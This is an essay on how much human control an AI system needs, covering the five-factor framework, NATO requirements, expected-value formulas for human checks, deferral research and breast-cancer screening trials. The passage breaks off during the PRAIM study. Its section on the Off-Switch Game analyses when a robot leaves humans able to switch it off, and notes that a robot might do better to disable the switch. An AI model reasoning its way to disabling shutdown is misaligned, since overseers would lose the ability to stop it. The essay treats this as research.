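# How much human control an AI system needs, given its speed, reliability, possible harm, tolerated risk and benefit

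## The five factors and the meaning of human control

Human control of an AI system is the ability of people to understand, choose, limit, stop or change what the system does. Most writers on the subject agree that people should keep some control, but they agree much less on how much a particular system needs. The answer can differ between two functions of the same machine. In an example from the National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control Over AI-Infused Systems* (2022), NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles and point their own antennas and solar panels, while controllers on Earth choose the longer-term destinations and deal with equipment failures. A radio signal takes roughly three to twenty-two minutes to travel between the planets, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth the way a driver steers a car. The rover could stop at every rock and wait for instructions, which would be safe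 enough, but it would cover very little ground. Steering itself lets the rover travel farther, but letting it choose its destination would bring almost no benefit, since controllers can take a day to decide with little loss and a poor choice can waste a large part of a mission.

Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, took up the general question in a paper for NATO, *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems* (2019). They named five factors that may affect the level of control a system needs in a given context: the speed required, trust in the system's output, the consequences of its actions, the risk that people consider acceptable, and the operational benefit. They listed these as a gap in knowledge, a matter for further research, and gave no method for weighing one against another. (Boardman's own later paper dates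 this one to 2017. That can't be right, because its references include work from 2019, and other authors cite it as a paper of that year.)

### What each factor means

The speed required, or tempo, is how fast a system must act to have its effect. Point-defence systems, which shoot down missiles in the last moments before impact, have a very high tempo because a correct decision that comes ten seconds late may be useless. The rover's tempo is low because the rock will still be there tomorrow. Tempo is different from how fast a machine can act. Plenty of software answers in milliseconds when nobody would be worse off if it took an hour, and in those cases its speed is no reason to leave people out of the decision.

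Trust is confidence in the system's output, and it is calibrated when it matches the system's measured reliability in that particular use. A rover might have an excellent record among boulders on firm ground but no record on soft sand, and controllers who trusted it equally on sand would be trusting it too much. One common form of excessive trust is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. Researchers at the University of York call justified confidence "assurance", and they ask for it in the human controls as well as in the machine. This seems right, because an override that no operator has ever used under pressure also has unknown reliability.

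Consequence covers how severe the harm from a wrong action would be and how far it could be undone. Homeowners let a thermostat run the heating because a mistake only leaves the house chilly for an hour. By contrast, NASA's rover Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand in 2009 and never got out. More severe harm isn't always harder to undo. A bank can sometimes recover a large payment sent to the wrong account, but nobody can take back even a minor secret once it is public.

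Acceptable risk is the expected harm that whoever is responsible is willing to tolerate. People decide how much that is, so testing the machine can't reveal it. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) describes two NATO allies that operate the same autonomous kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) but have different national thresholds for permitting a lethal action. He asks whose threshold governs, and he wants each state to declare its own in machine-readable form before the allies deploy anything together. The weapon is equally reliable for both allies and would do the same damage, but they require different levels of control over it, so a system's technical specification alone can't determine the right level.

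Operational benefit is what people gain by letting the system act, such as lives saved, work done or an attack stopped. It counts in favour of less human control only to the extent that people can't get it while keeping that control. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on Ukraine, reports that one brigade lost up to seventy percent of its drone operators in a single week, and that Ukraine's defence minister wants to remove operators from the battlefield. The benefit would be enormous, but not all of it depends on autonomy. The minister's near-term goal is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would save many of the same lives with a person still at the controls.

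Trust, once calibrated, gives the chance of a wrong action, and consequence is the harm that action would do. Acceptable risk limits the two combined, and benefit is weighed against them (the next section shows the calculation). Tempo mostly determines how much control people can exercise, rather than how much they should.

### From a ladder to six dimensions

"Level of control" implies an ordered scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated underwater machines, set out one with ten levels. At level one, a person makes the decision alone. Further up the scale, the computer offers options, and at a higher level it recommends one. At level five it acts if the person approves, at level six it gives the person time to stop it, and at level seven it acts and then reports what it did. At level ten the computer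 decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

Boardman and Butcher found this too simple, because control has several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and they can change while the system is running. For example, two operators who must each approve an action before it happens are both at level five, even if one has ten minutes, live video and a colleague to ask, while the other has four seconds and a coloured box on a screen.

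Sheridan had already partly moved away from the single ladder. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer sets the level of automation separately for each stage, so a system might collect and sort data with almost no human help but leave the choice of action to a person. The designer first considers how the automation would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, then how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of a wrong outcome would be. The three researchers accepted a lot of automation for collecting and analysing information, provided it was reliable. They advised more restraint for decisions where errors would have serious consequences, except in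 emergencies that leave people no time to respond, such as when a nuclear reactor must drop its control rods automatically.

A design method published in 2000, nineteen years before Boardman and Butcher wrote, therefore already included reliability, possible harm and lack of time. The gap they identified is narrower than the list of five factors suggests, but it remains because the 2000 model is an ordered set of questions for a designer, and two competent designers could use it and arrive at different levels.

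Boardman and Butcher's own replacement for the ladder consists of six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, set out again in 2024. They are easiest to follow with a case in mind, say an operator who supervises a surveillance drone:

- Freedom of choice is the degree to which the operator can pick from all the possible courses of action. A screen that offers only "continue" and "return to base" gives little of it.
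- Ability to affect the system is the means to change what the drone does, either live or beforehand, by setting bounds on it.
- Time means enough of it to take in the information, decide, and change the drone's behaviour if necessary.
- Understanding of the situation means an accurate enough picture of what is happening around the drone to make an informed choice.
- Understanding of the system means knowing the drone's state, how good its information is, and why it recommends what it recommends.
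- Ability to predict means being able to foresee how the drone will behave in different circumstances, for instance when the weather turns or someone jams its navigation signal.

A high score on one dimension doesn't obviously make up for a very low score on another. An operator with a perfect picture of the ground can't intervene without a working command link. Even a working stop command may be of limited use. The York researchers point out that a self-driving car can pull over, whereas a ship might have to carry on for several days to reach port, or hold its position until a rescue mission arrives.

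*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) divides human control of weapons into five facets: awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon and its settings to the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Accountability, meaning who answers for the result afterwards, has no counterpart among the six dimensions, which all concern what the person at the controls can do or know.

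It belongs to what Boardman and Butcher call meaningful human control, which serves legal and moral obligations. What they call effective human control serves performance, with people kept involved because the system then works better and carries less risk. Their definition of human control covers both purposes, as "the ability to make timely, informed choices to influence AI-based systems" for the best possible operational outcome. In the separate literature on the moral purpose, *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from concern about a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no human is properly answerable, and from the principle that humans should remain in control of, and so morally responsible for, the relevant military decisions.

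The two purposes of human control, performance and responsibility, usually support the same choices, but they can conflict. A rule that an officer must approve every shot may keep someone answerable but let an incoming missile through. A machine might also perform very well with nobody answerable for what it does. Anyone who asks how much control a system needs should probably say which purpose they mean, because better reliability weakens the case for a human check based on performance much more than the case based on responsibility.

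### When people exercise control

People usually classify human control by where a person sits relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. For weapons, the Cipher Brief defines "out of the loop" as the system selecting targets and applying force without human authorization, supervision or intervention.

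A system that nobody is watching may still be under fairly tight control, because people can set limits in advance on where, when and for how long it may act, and on what. Automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but, as War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes, only within narrow limits and according to parameters that a human set beforehand. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for both limits set before the event and action taken in real time, and "oversight" for policy, governance and review after the event. An audit that finds last month's errors is therefore oversight rather than control, because it did not prevent them.

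Boardman and McNeish give four reasons why watching a system in real time may not be feasible. An enemy or the environment may cut communications. The system may have to respond too fast for a person to follow, as in point defence. There may be more systems than people to supervise them, or the information may be too complex for anyone to understand. Limits set in advance may then be the only control left. Setting them takes a lot of foresight, because someone has to anticipate technical, moral and legal contingencies, such as a school bus entering the permitted area. Boardman and McNeish also report the philosopher Steven Umbrello's view that control over a system's design is stricter than control during its use, because an operator on the loop may not understand why the system behaves as it does.

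The phrase "level of control" covers two quantities that need to be kept separate. Required control is how much control a system should be under in its context. Achievable control is how much people can exercise, given their time, information and attention. A shorter deadline reduces achievable control. It affects required control only indirectly, when waiting would lose the benefit and the benefit is large enough to justify acting without a check.

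When a system needs more human control than people can exercise, an organisation can slow it down, narrow its task, add people, rely more on limits set in advance, or leave it switched off. It can also claim to have control that it lacks. The Cipher Brief's piece argues that in Ukraine safeguards can remain in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review and the fighting moves faster than people can react. Diplomats in the UN talks on autonomous weapons call this nominal human control. Boardman and McNeish connect it with Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone", which describes a person whose role in the system is to take the blame for events they had little power to change.

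### Requirements with blanks in them

It is hard to rule out nominal control in a contract or an acceptance test without a way to measure real control. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) still found it unclear how to turn the concept into concrete and verifiable design requirements. Boardman and McNeish present the most direct attempt, a set of model requirements that the NATO research group HFM-330 drafted from the six dimensions. One requires the system to give trained people "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict its behaviour, decide what to do and do it. The square brackets, which are in the original, mark criteria that each project must work out for itself. Each project must also work out the tests, which would probably involve real users in live or simulated conditions.

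Seven of the nine requirements leave "sufficient" undefined: sufficient freedom of choice, sufficient functionality, sufficient time, and sufficient accuracy in four kinds of understanding or prediction. The other two cover suitable training environments and the ability to constrain the system's effects, for example by time, place or permitted action. Limits set in advance are therefore the only form of control in the set that an engineer could start to specify without first deciding what "sufficient" means, although someone still has to choose the limits. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as something unambiguous and testable or measurable, so by their standard the seven are templates until someone defines "sufficient".

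Testing alone won't fill in the blanks in the requirements. Suppose trials show that nineteen out of twenty trained operators can understand, decide and intervene within forty seconds, and that the system waits forty seconds before it acts. Whether that is enough time depends on what happens in the twentieth case. It surely is enough for a drone choosing its route to a photograph, but one failure in twenty looks far too many for a drone choosing whom to shoot. How many failures would be few enough depends on the consequences and the acceptable risk. Filling in the blanks therefore means weighing the five factors, which Boardman and Butcher did not do.

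HFM-330 has since finished its work. Its report, NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025 and was released publicly on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group sorts control by when people exercise it, whether one person holds it or several share it, and whether it is direct or indirect. It also offers 17 methods, ranging from design guidelines and measures of situational awareness to training for whole organisations. To show how these fit together, it uses a "bow-tie" model that runs from the individual human and machine up to organisations and societies. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, including Boardman, had set out the model earlier in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024).

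These methods are for securing control, and may be useful to a project that already knows how much control it needs. The published findings contain no rule or calculation for deciding how much is needed. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group stresses that there is no universal solution and hopes that the 17 methods will form the basis for further research.

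## When a human check is worth its cost

In a simple case, one calculation can include all five factors. Suppose a system proposes actions one at a time, and the organisation running it can let it act unchecked, have a person approve each action first, or leave it switched off. The formula below is an illustration with invented numbers. It closely resembles several published methods but isn't taken from any of them.

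### The formula

Let e be the share of the system's actions that are wrong, C the harm that a wrong action does, and B the benefit of a right one. Harm and benefit are in the same units, and doing nothing is worth zero. The average value of an unchecked action is then

(1 − e)B − eC

Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases (e = 0.02), a wrong action does 1,000 units of harm and a right one brings 10 units of benefit. The average benefit per action is 9.8 units and the average harm is 20, a net loss of 10.2. Here, a system that is right 98% of the time is worse than no system, because one wrong action cancels the benefit of a hundred right ones.

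Now add a person who must approve each action. Let h be the share of wrong actions that this person catches, f the share of right actions that they block by mistake, and K the cost of checking, including the cost of the delay. The check adds

ehC − (1 − e)fB − K

which is the harm it prevents, minus the benefit it loses, minus its own cost. A checker with enough time might catch 70% of the wrong actions and block 5% of the right ones. If K is 1, the check adds 14 − 0.49 − 1 = 12.51, and the value of running the system rises from −10.2 to +2.31.

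A hurried checker might catch only 5% of the wrong actions and block 30% of the right ones. The check then adds 1 (harm prevented) − 2.94 (benefit blocked) − 1 (cost of the check) = −2.94. The total falls to −13.14, which is worse than with no check and much worse than leaving the system off. Even if the check cost nothing, it would still lower the total, because the benefit it blocks is greater than the harm it prevents.

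When the machine acts too fast for people to keep up, a human check is worthless, but unchecked action is still unacceptable because it is worth −10.2. One solution is to limit in advance what the machine may do, for example by capping the size of a payment. If such limits cut the harm of a wrong action from 1,000 to 100, unchecked action is worth +7.8. Even the unhurried check would then reduce the value slightly, by 0.09.

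In practice, the limits would also rule out some useful actions. Even if they removed half of the benefit in this example, the limited system would still be worth 2.9, slightly more than the original system with an unhurried checker.

### Acceptable risk as a ceiling

A positive value doesn't mean the risk is acceptable. In the formula, a large enough benefit can offset any amount of harm, and whoever is responsible may not accept that. One way to include acceptable risk is to cap the harm that remains after checking, which is e(1 − h)C per action.

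| Choice | Average value per action | Remaining harm per action |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system off | 0 | 0 |
| Act unchecked | −10.2 | 20 |
| Unhurried check | +2.31 | 6 |
| Hurried check | −13.14 | 19 |
| Limits set in advance, no check | +7.8 | 2 |

With a ceiling of 5, the unhurried check fails even though its value is positive, and the limited system passes without a check. To bring the original system under the ceiling, the checker would have to catch 75% of the wrong actions instead of 70%. On these numbers, "[sufficient time]" in NATO's model requirement could be defined as the time trained people need to catch 75% of wrong actions.

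A ceiling of this kind limits only the harm the system does by acting. An air defence system that never fired would stay under every such ceiling, even though it stopped no missiles. The formula counts each stopped missile as part of B, so the ceiling works better alongside the calculation than as a replacement for it.

The time available to the checker affects h, f and K. With 20 units of expected harm per action, raising h by one percentage point is worth 0.2 units. If each extra second of delay carries a penalty of 0.1 units, an extra second is worthwhile only if it raises h by at least half a percentage point. Where the benefit vanishes after a deadline, as in point defence, a check that overruns has the same result as not acting, with the added effort of the check.

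Calibrated trust enters the calculation through the error rate, e. With the unhurried checker and everything else as in the example, the check is worthwhile when e is above about 0.2%. Without a check, the system breaks even at an error rate of about 1%. Between those two rates, the system is worth running alone, but it's worth more with someone checking it. Above about 2.75%, it loses value even with the check, and the organisation should switch it off or narrow its task. The standard for leaving the system unchecked is therefore nearly five times as strict as the standard for breaking even without a check.

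### Referring only the doubtful cases

So far every action has had the same chance of being wrong. Many systems attach a probability to each answer, so a person need only check the doubtful ones. C. K. Chow published the best rule for doing this in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the rule using one penalty for a wrong answer and another for declining to answer. The machine answers a case when the expected penalty for answering is lower than the penalty for declining, and otherwise passes the case on. In an example with two possible answers from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, so the machine should answer only when the probability of one answer is above 0.8.

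When the checker is perfect, with h at 1 and f at 0, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. A check then adds eC − K, so a case should go to a person whenever eC is greater than K. With C at 1,000 and K at 1, a person should check any case with more than one chance in a thousand of being wrong. For the unhurried checker, who misses some errors and blocks some good actions, the threshold is about two in a thousand.

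Separating easy cases from hard ones can matter more than improving the checker. Suppose the 2% error rate is an average over 1,000 cases, of which 900 are easy, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 100 are hard, with a rate of 19.1%. An organisation that lets the machine handle the easy cases alone and does not act on the hard ones gets 8.09 per case, compared with 2.31 for checking everything. Acting on the hard cases would be worthwhile only if a person caught more than 96% of their errors. These results depend on the machine correctly identifying the hard cases. If it were highly confident in its wrong answers, its worst mistakes would be among the cases nobody checks.

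Chow's rule requires someone to measure the burden of declining a case in the same units as the harm, which is sometimes impossible (staff hours against injuries, say). Franc and colleagues describe an alternative, which they credit to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek. Whoever is responsible sets the acceptable risk as a maximum average harm in the cases the machine handles, and the machine handles as many cases as it can without exceeding that maximum. Franc and colleagues added a version in which the machine must handle at least a given share of the cases, with as little harm as possible. That would suit a clinic with only enough doctors to review one scan in ten.

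They proved that the same kind of rule is optimal in all three versions. The machine ranks cases by expected harm, handles those below some threshold and declines those above it. (If many cases sit exactly on the threshold, it may have to choose among them at random.) So an organisation can start from a price, a ceiling or a staffing level, and only the threshold changes.

Because Pietraszek's version averages harm across cases, it can lead a machine to take actions that are expected to do more harm than good. In the example with easy and hard cases, the easy cases have an expected harm of only 1 each, well below the ceiling of 5. A machine that must handle as many cases as the ceiling allows would therefore also take on 19 of the hard cases, each with an expected harm of 191 and an expected benefit of about 8. A ceiling on average harm needs a second condition, that each action be worth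 taking in itself.

### When the person may be worse than the machine

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty for declining a case no matter who takes over, so it doesn't address whether a person would do better. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the expected value of having a human detect failures with that of having automation do it. The comparison requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for each, the benefits of correct decisions and harms of wrong ones, and how often failures occur.

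How often failures occur can by itself determine whether a human or an automatic detector is the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a human misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal periods, while a detector misses 1% and raises a false alarm in 2%. A missed failure causes a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm a loss of 10. If one period in a hundred contains a failure, the average loss per period is about 2 with the human and 0.3 with the detector, so the detector is better. If only one period in ten thousand contains a failure, the average loss is 0.03 with the human and 0.2 with the detector, nearly all of it from false alarms, so the human is better.

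Research on "learning to defer" trains a machine to make this comparison case by case, so that it learns both what to answer and when to hand over to an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the idea to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who in 2016 trained a predictor together with a rule for when it should decline, and to Madras and colleagues, who included human experts' decisions in the cost. The machine incurs the cost of its own error if it answers, and a cost specific to the expert and the case if it defers, which can reflect the expert's errors and fees. Because the true cost is difficult to minimise directly, researchers train the machine to minimise a substitute called a surrogate loss. Much of the mathematics in the field is about proving that a low surrogate loss means a low true cost.

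Learning to defer can give a different result from Chow's rule in either direction. If the machine has a 20% chance of being wrong about a blurred scan, Chow's rule with a low penalty for declining sends the scan to a person. A machine that has learned to defer would keep the scan if the available doctor had been wrong about 40% of blurred scans. It might also hand over a scan it was likely to classify correctly if the doctor was almost never wrong about scans of that type.

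A doctor may judge cases less well at the end of a shift than in the morning, and may also have a queue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts who change over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers experts who get more requests than they can handle promptly. In such cases, h, f and K in the formula depend on how many other cases the machine has already sent to the same person. If an organisation measures its checkers on ten cases a day and then sends them two hundred, the measurements won't show how they perform at that load.

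Learning to defer is mainly about performance, and it doesn't necessarily give people more control. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) concerns machines that learn to correct the expert's answers, so they can consult someone without having to accept the answer. This might well reduce errors, but a person whose answer the machine may overrule only provides information and can't stop the machine from acting.

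### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Asking a person also burdens that person. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) includes this burden in its analysis of LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. Each choice has one value if the user wants the service and another if not, so its expected value changes linearly with the probability that the user wants it. The best choice is the one with the highest expected value at the estimated probability.

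In this example, the values are invented and range from zero to one. Acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants the action and 0.8 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6 in the same two cases. LookOut should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is below one third, ask when it is between one third and three quarters, and act without asking when it is above three quarters.

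The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the probability needed for action. That probability falls when a user who wants the service is in a hurry, because doing nothing is then worse. Asking can also become too annoying to be worth doing at any probability. With the values above, if the annoyance of a question rose by just over 0.14, the middle range would disappear and LookOut would go straight from doing nothing to acting.

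LookOut also handled uncertainty by doing less. When it couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. The user could correct a wrong week with a couple of clicks, whereas a wrong appointment might make them miss a meeting. Doing less therefore reduces C in the formula.

LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly, without putting a value on any outcome. Horvitz notes that such thresholds still imply values. Any organisation that sends cases to a person when the system's confidence is below 90% likewise seems to have set a value on avoiding errors relative to staff time, even if no one there discussed it.

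LookOut's users could easily answer its question because they knew whether they wanted a meeting. But an officer asked to confirm that a vehicle on a screen is military may have no more information than the machine.

### Leaving a person able to stop the machine

A check also depends on the machine leaving it in place. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a machine has a reason to do that. In their game a robot aims to maximise a human's benefit but is unsure what the human values. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off. If U is the value of the action to the human and π(U) the probability that the human lets an action of that value go ahead, the robot's gain from waiting is

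Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the expected value, given what the robot believes. The first term is what waiting is worth, and the second is the best the robot could do without the human.

If the human always allows good actions and always stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the human's decision reveals which it is. The earlier example fits this game, with U equal to 10 in 98% of cases and −1,000 in the rest. A robot without a human should switch itself off, since acting is worth −10.2. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.8, waiting for the unhurried checker is worth 3.31, and waiting for the hurried one is worth −12.14. These are the formula's results before subtracting K, because the game doesn't account for the human's time.

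But if the robot is certain what the action is worth, it gains nothing by waiting for the human, and it loses if the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's job is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived

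Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here C stands for the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, instead of for harm, and π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. The robot gains from waiting if it is unsure enough and the human's decisions follow the value of the action closely enough. If they don't follow it at all, the first term is zero and the human is no more useful than a random power cut. π′ is also zero for someone who approves everything, so the equation describes nominal control fairly exactly.

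This model makes the human rather too reliable by assuming that mistakes become exponentially less likely as the stakes rise. The human therefore errs mostly when little is at stake and stops nearly every disaster. The hurried checker in the example, by contrast, misses 95% of errors that do 1,000 units of harm. We need experiments on automation bias to tell which of the two is closer to how real people behave.

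An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but making it extremely unsure wouldn't solve the problem either, because it then wouldn't be much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that in their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human. If it had another source, it might do better to disable the off switch, find out what the human wants and then decide.

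Later papers have changed the game's structure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's ignorance as uncertainty about which game it is playing. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also covers humans with limited rationality and outcomes that can't be ranked against each other. The trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability seems likely to hold despite these changes, because it follows from the value of information and depends little on the game's details.

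### Objections to the calculation

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows e. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes this point about Chow's rule, which is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, and that is impossible in practice. The problem is worse in new conditions, where there may be no record from which to estimate e.

A partial reply is to use the highest error rate consistent with the evidence. After n trials without an error, that rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. In the example, the organisation would need about 300 error-free trials before it could be confident that unchecked action at least breaks even, and about 1,400 before it could drop the unhurried check. Trials on firm ground can't be counted as evidence about soft sand. The check also produces some of the evidence. An organisation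 that removes the check because errors have become rare may not notice when they become common again, so there's a good case for continuing to check a random sample.

Human and machine errors also tend to coincide, because fog or a misleading document can cause both to err. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and a person working alone is wrong in 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.2% of cases, and the remaining harm would be 2, below the ceiling of 5. But if the person is also wrong in half of the cases the machine gets wrong, both are wrong in 1% of cases and the remaining harm is 10, above the ceiling. The formula accounts for this overlap only if someone measures h, the share of the machine's errors that the person catches, on those errors instead of relying on the person's general accuracy.

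Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a related arrangement, in which an automatic alarm alerts a human who then looks at partly the same noisy information. Designers usually set the alarm's sensitivity to make the alarm itself as accurate as possible. The analysis showed that this isn't the best setting for the human and the alarm together, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account. Measuring the machine and the person separately and multiplying the results is therefore unreliable, because it misses both the errors they share and their effects on each other.

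Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose the limited system, worth +7.8, also has a one-in-a-million chance per action of doing ten million units of harm. That adds 10 to the expected harm and lowers the total to −2.2. Testing wouldn't reveal this, because ruling out such a rate would take about three million clean trials. The calculation isn't much help when the sign of the result depends on a single term that nobody can measure. It is probably best to limit C directly. A payment system that can't send more than £500 can't lose ten million in one payment, however often it is wrong, as long as the cap works and the system can't get around it by making thousands of payments. Whoever is responsible can also limit the worst single outcome, not just the average. Sheridan and Parasuraman discussed criteria other than expected value.

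The remaining objection is that some harms shouldn't be measured on the same scale as benefits at all. A ceiling on harm partly answers this, because nobody has to say how many saved hours are worth an injury. But someone still has to choose the number, and whoever picks 5 when 4 was possible at some extra cost has decided that the difference wasn't worth that cost, which is Horvitz's point about thresholds.

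Some people hold that certain decisions belong to a person regardless of the calculated value, a position that appears in several of the written rules on weapons. They can still use the formula after excluding the options they reject. If they rule out unchecked action, the original system can run with the unhurried checker but should stay off with the hurried one, because requiring approval doesn't make a hurried person better at spotting errors. The limited system could run even with hurried approval, but it would be worth 3.96 per action instead of 7.8, so the principle would remove about half of its value.

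## Breast-cancer screening with one reader or two

Breast-cancer screening is one of the few fields with real numbers for this kind of calculation. Programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) every year or two, and radiologists check the images for signs of cancer. It rarely matters whether someone reads a mammogram today or next week, so people can have about as much control as a programme is willing to pay for. Programmes also eventually learn how well they did, because cancer registries record the tumours that readers missed.

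### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If at least one finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), this process makes screening more accurate and keeps recalls down, but it takes a lot of time from a profession already short of staff.

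Screening programmes use a second reader because the first one misses some cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), cite a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader did. A programme therefore needs about 2,300 second readings to find one extra cancer. At the fifty readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this takes a radiologist about 45 hours.

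A tumour that both readers miss may be diagnosed before the next screening as an interval cancer, which generally has a worse prognosis than a cancer found at screening. In about 20–30% of interval cancers, researchers who re-examine the woman's earlier mammograms find highly suspicious signs. In the opposite error, a false positive, readers recall a healthy woman, who then goes through some anxious days and perhaps a biopsy. Screening can also lead to overdiagnosis, where doctors find and treat a real cancer that would never have harmed the woman.

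### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used software to set how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The software, Transpara, gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. This is similar to Chow's rule, but the score sets the number of human readers. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists displayed these marks only after looking at the images themselves.

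After a radiographer took the mammograms, the hospital's image system randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, so before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. This kept radiologists who liked the software from choosing the AI-supported group more often.

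The scores sharply separated women by how likely they were to have cancer. Of the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 7% had a score of 10. These women had 85% of the cancers that screening found, or one cancer for every 14 of them. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, the single reader found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000.

The full trial covered almost 106,000 women. The detection and workload figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The figures for interval cancers and sensitivity come from the final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

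| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and practically the same number of false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, a press release reproduced by ecancer, reports a 12% reduction, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more,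 so the result narrowly met their criterion.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about eleven fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 were presumably tumours that ordinary screening would have found a round later, when they were larger. Others may have been overdiagnosed. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that most often lead to needless treatment, which is reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

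In MASAI, fewer women in the AI group had a second reader, but that group's readers also had risk scores and marks on the suspicious images. No group had both two readers and the AI for everyone, so the trial can't show how many more cancers readers would have found if every woman in the AI group had had a second reader. It shows fairly convincingly that one reader with this software, plus a second for the highest risk scores, can do at least as well as two readers without it.

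### PRAIM and the safety net

The German study PRAIM kept two radiologists for every woman and let them use AI as well. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites, more than four times as many women as in MASAI. Each radiologist chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, so the women were not randomly assigned. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the viewer.

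This caused trouble because the software's "normal" tags appeared in the list of examinations before the radiologists made their choice. Some of them read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched back to their old software for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four pictures at once. The researchers had to drop their original analysis plan and instead gave most weight to examinations that could have ended up in either group, judging by the readers and the tag.

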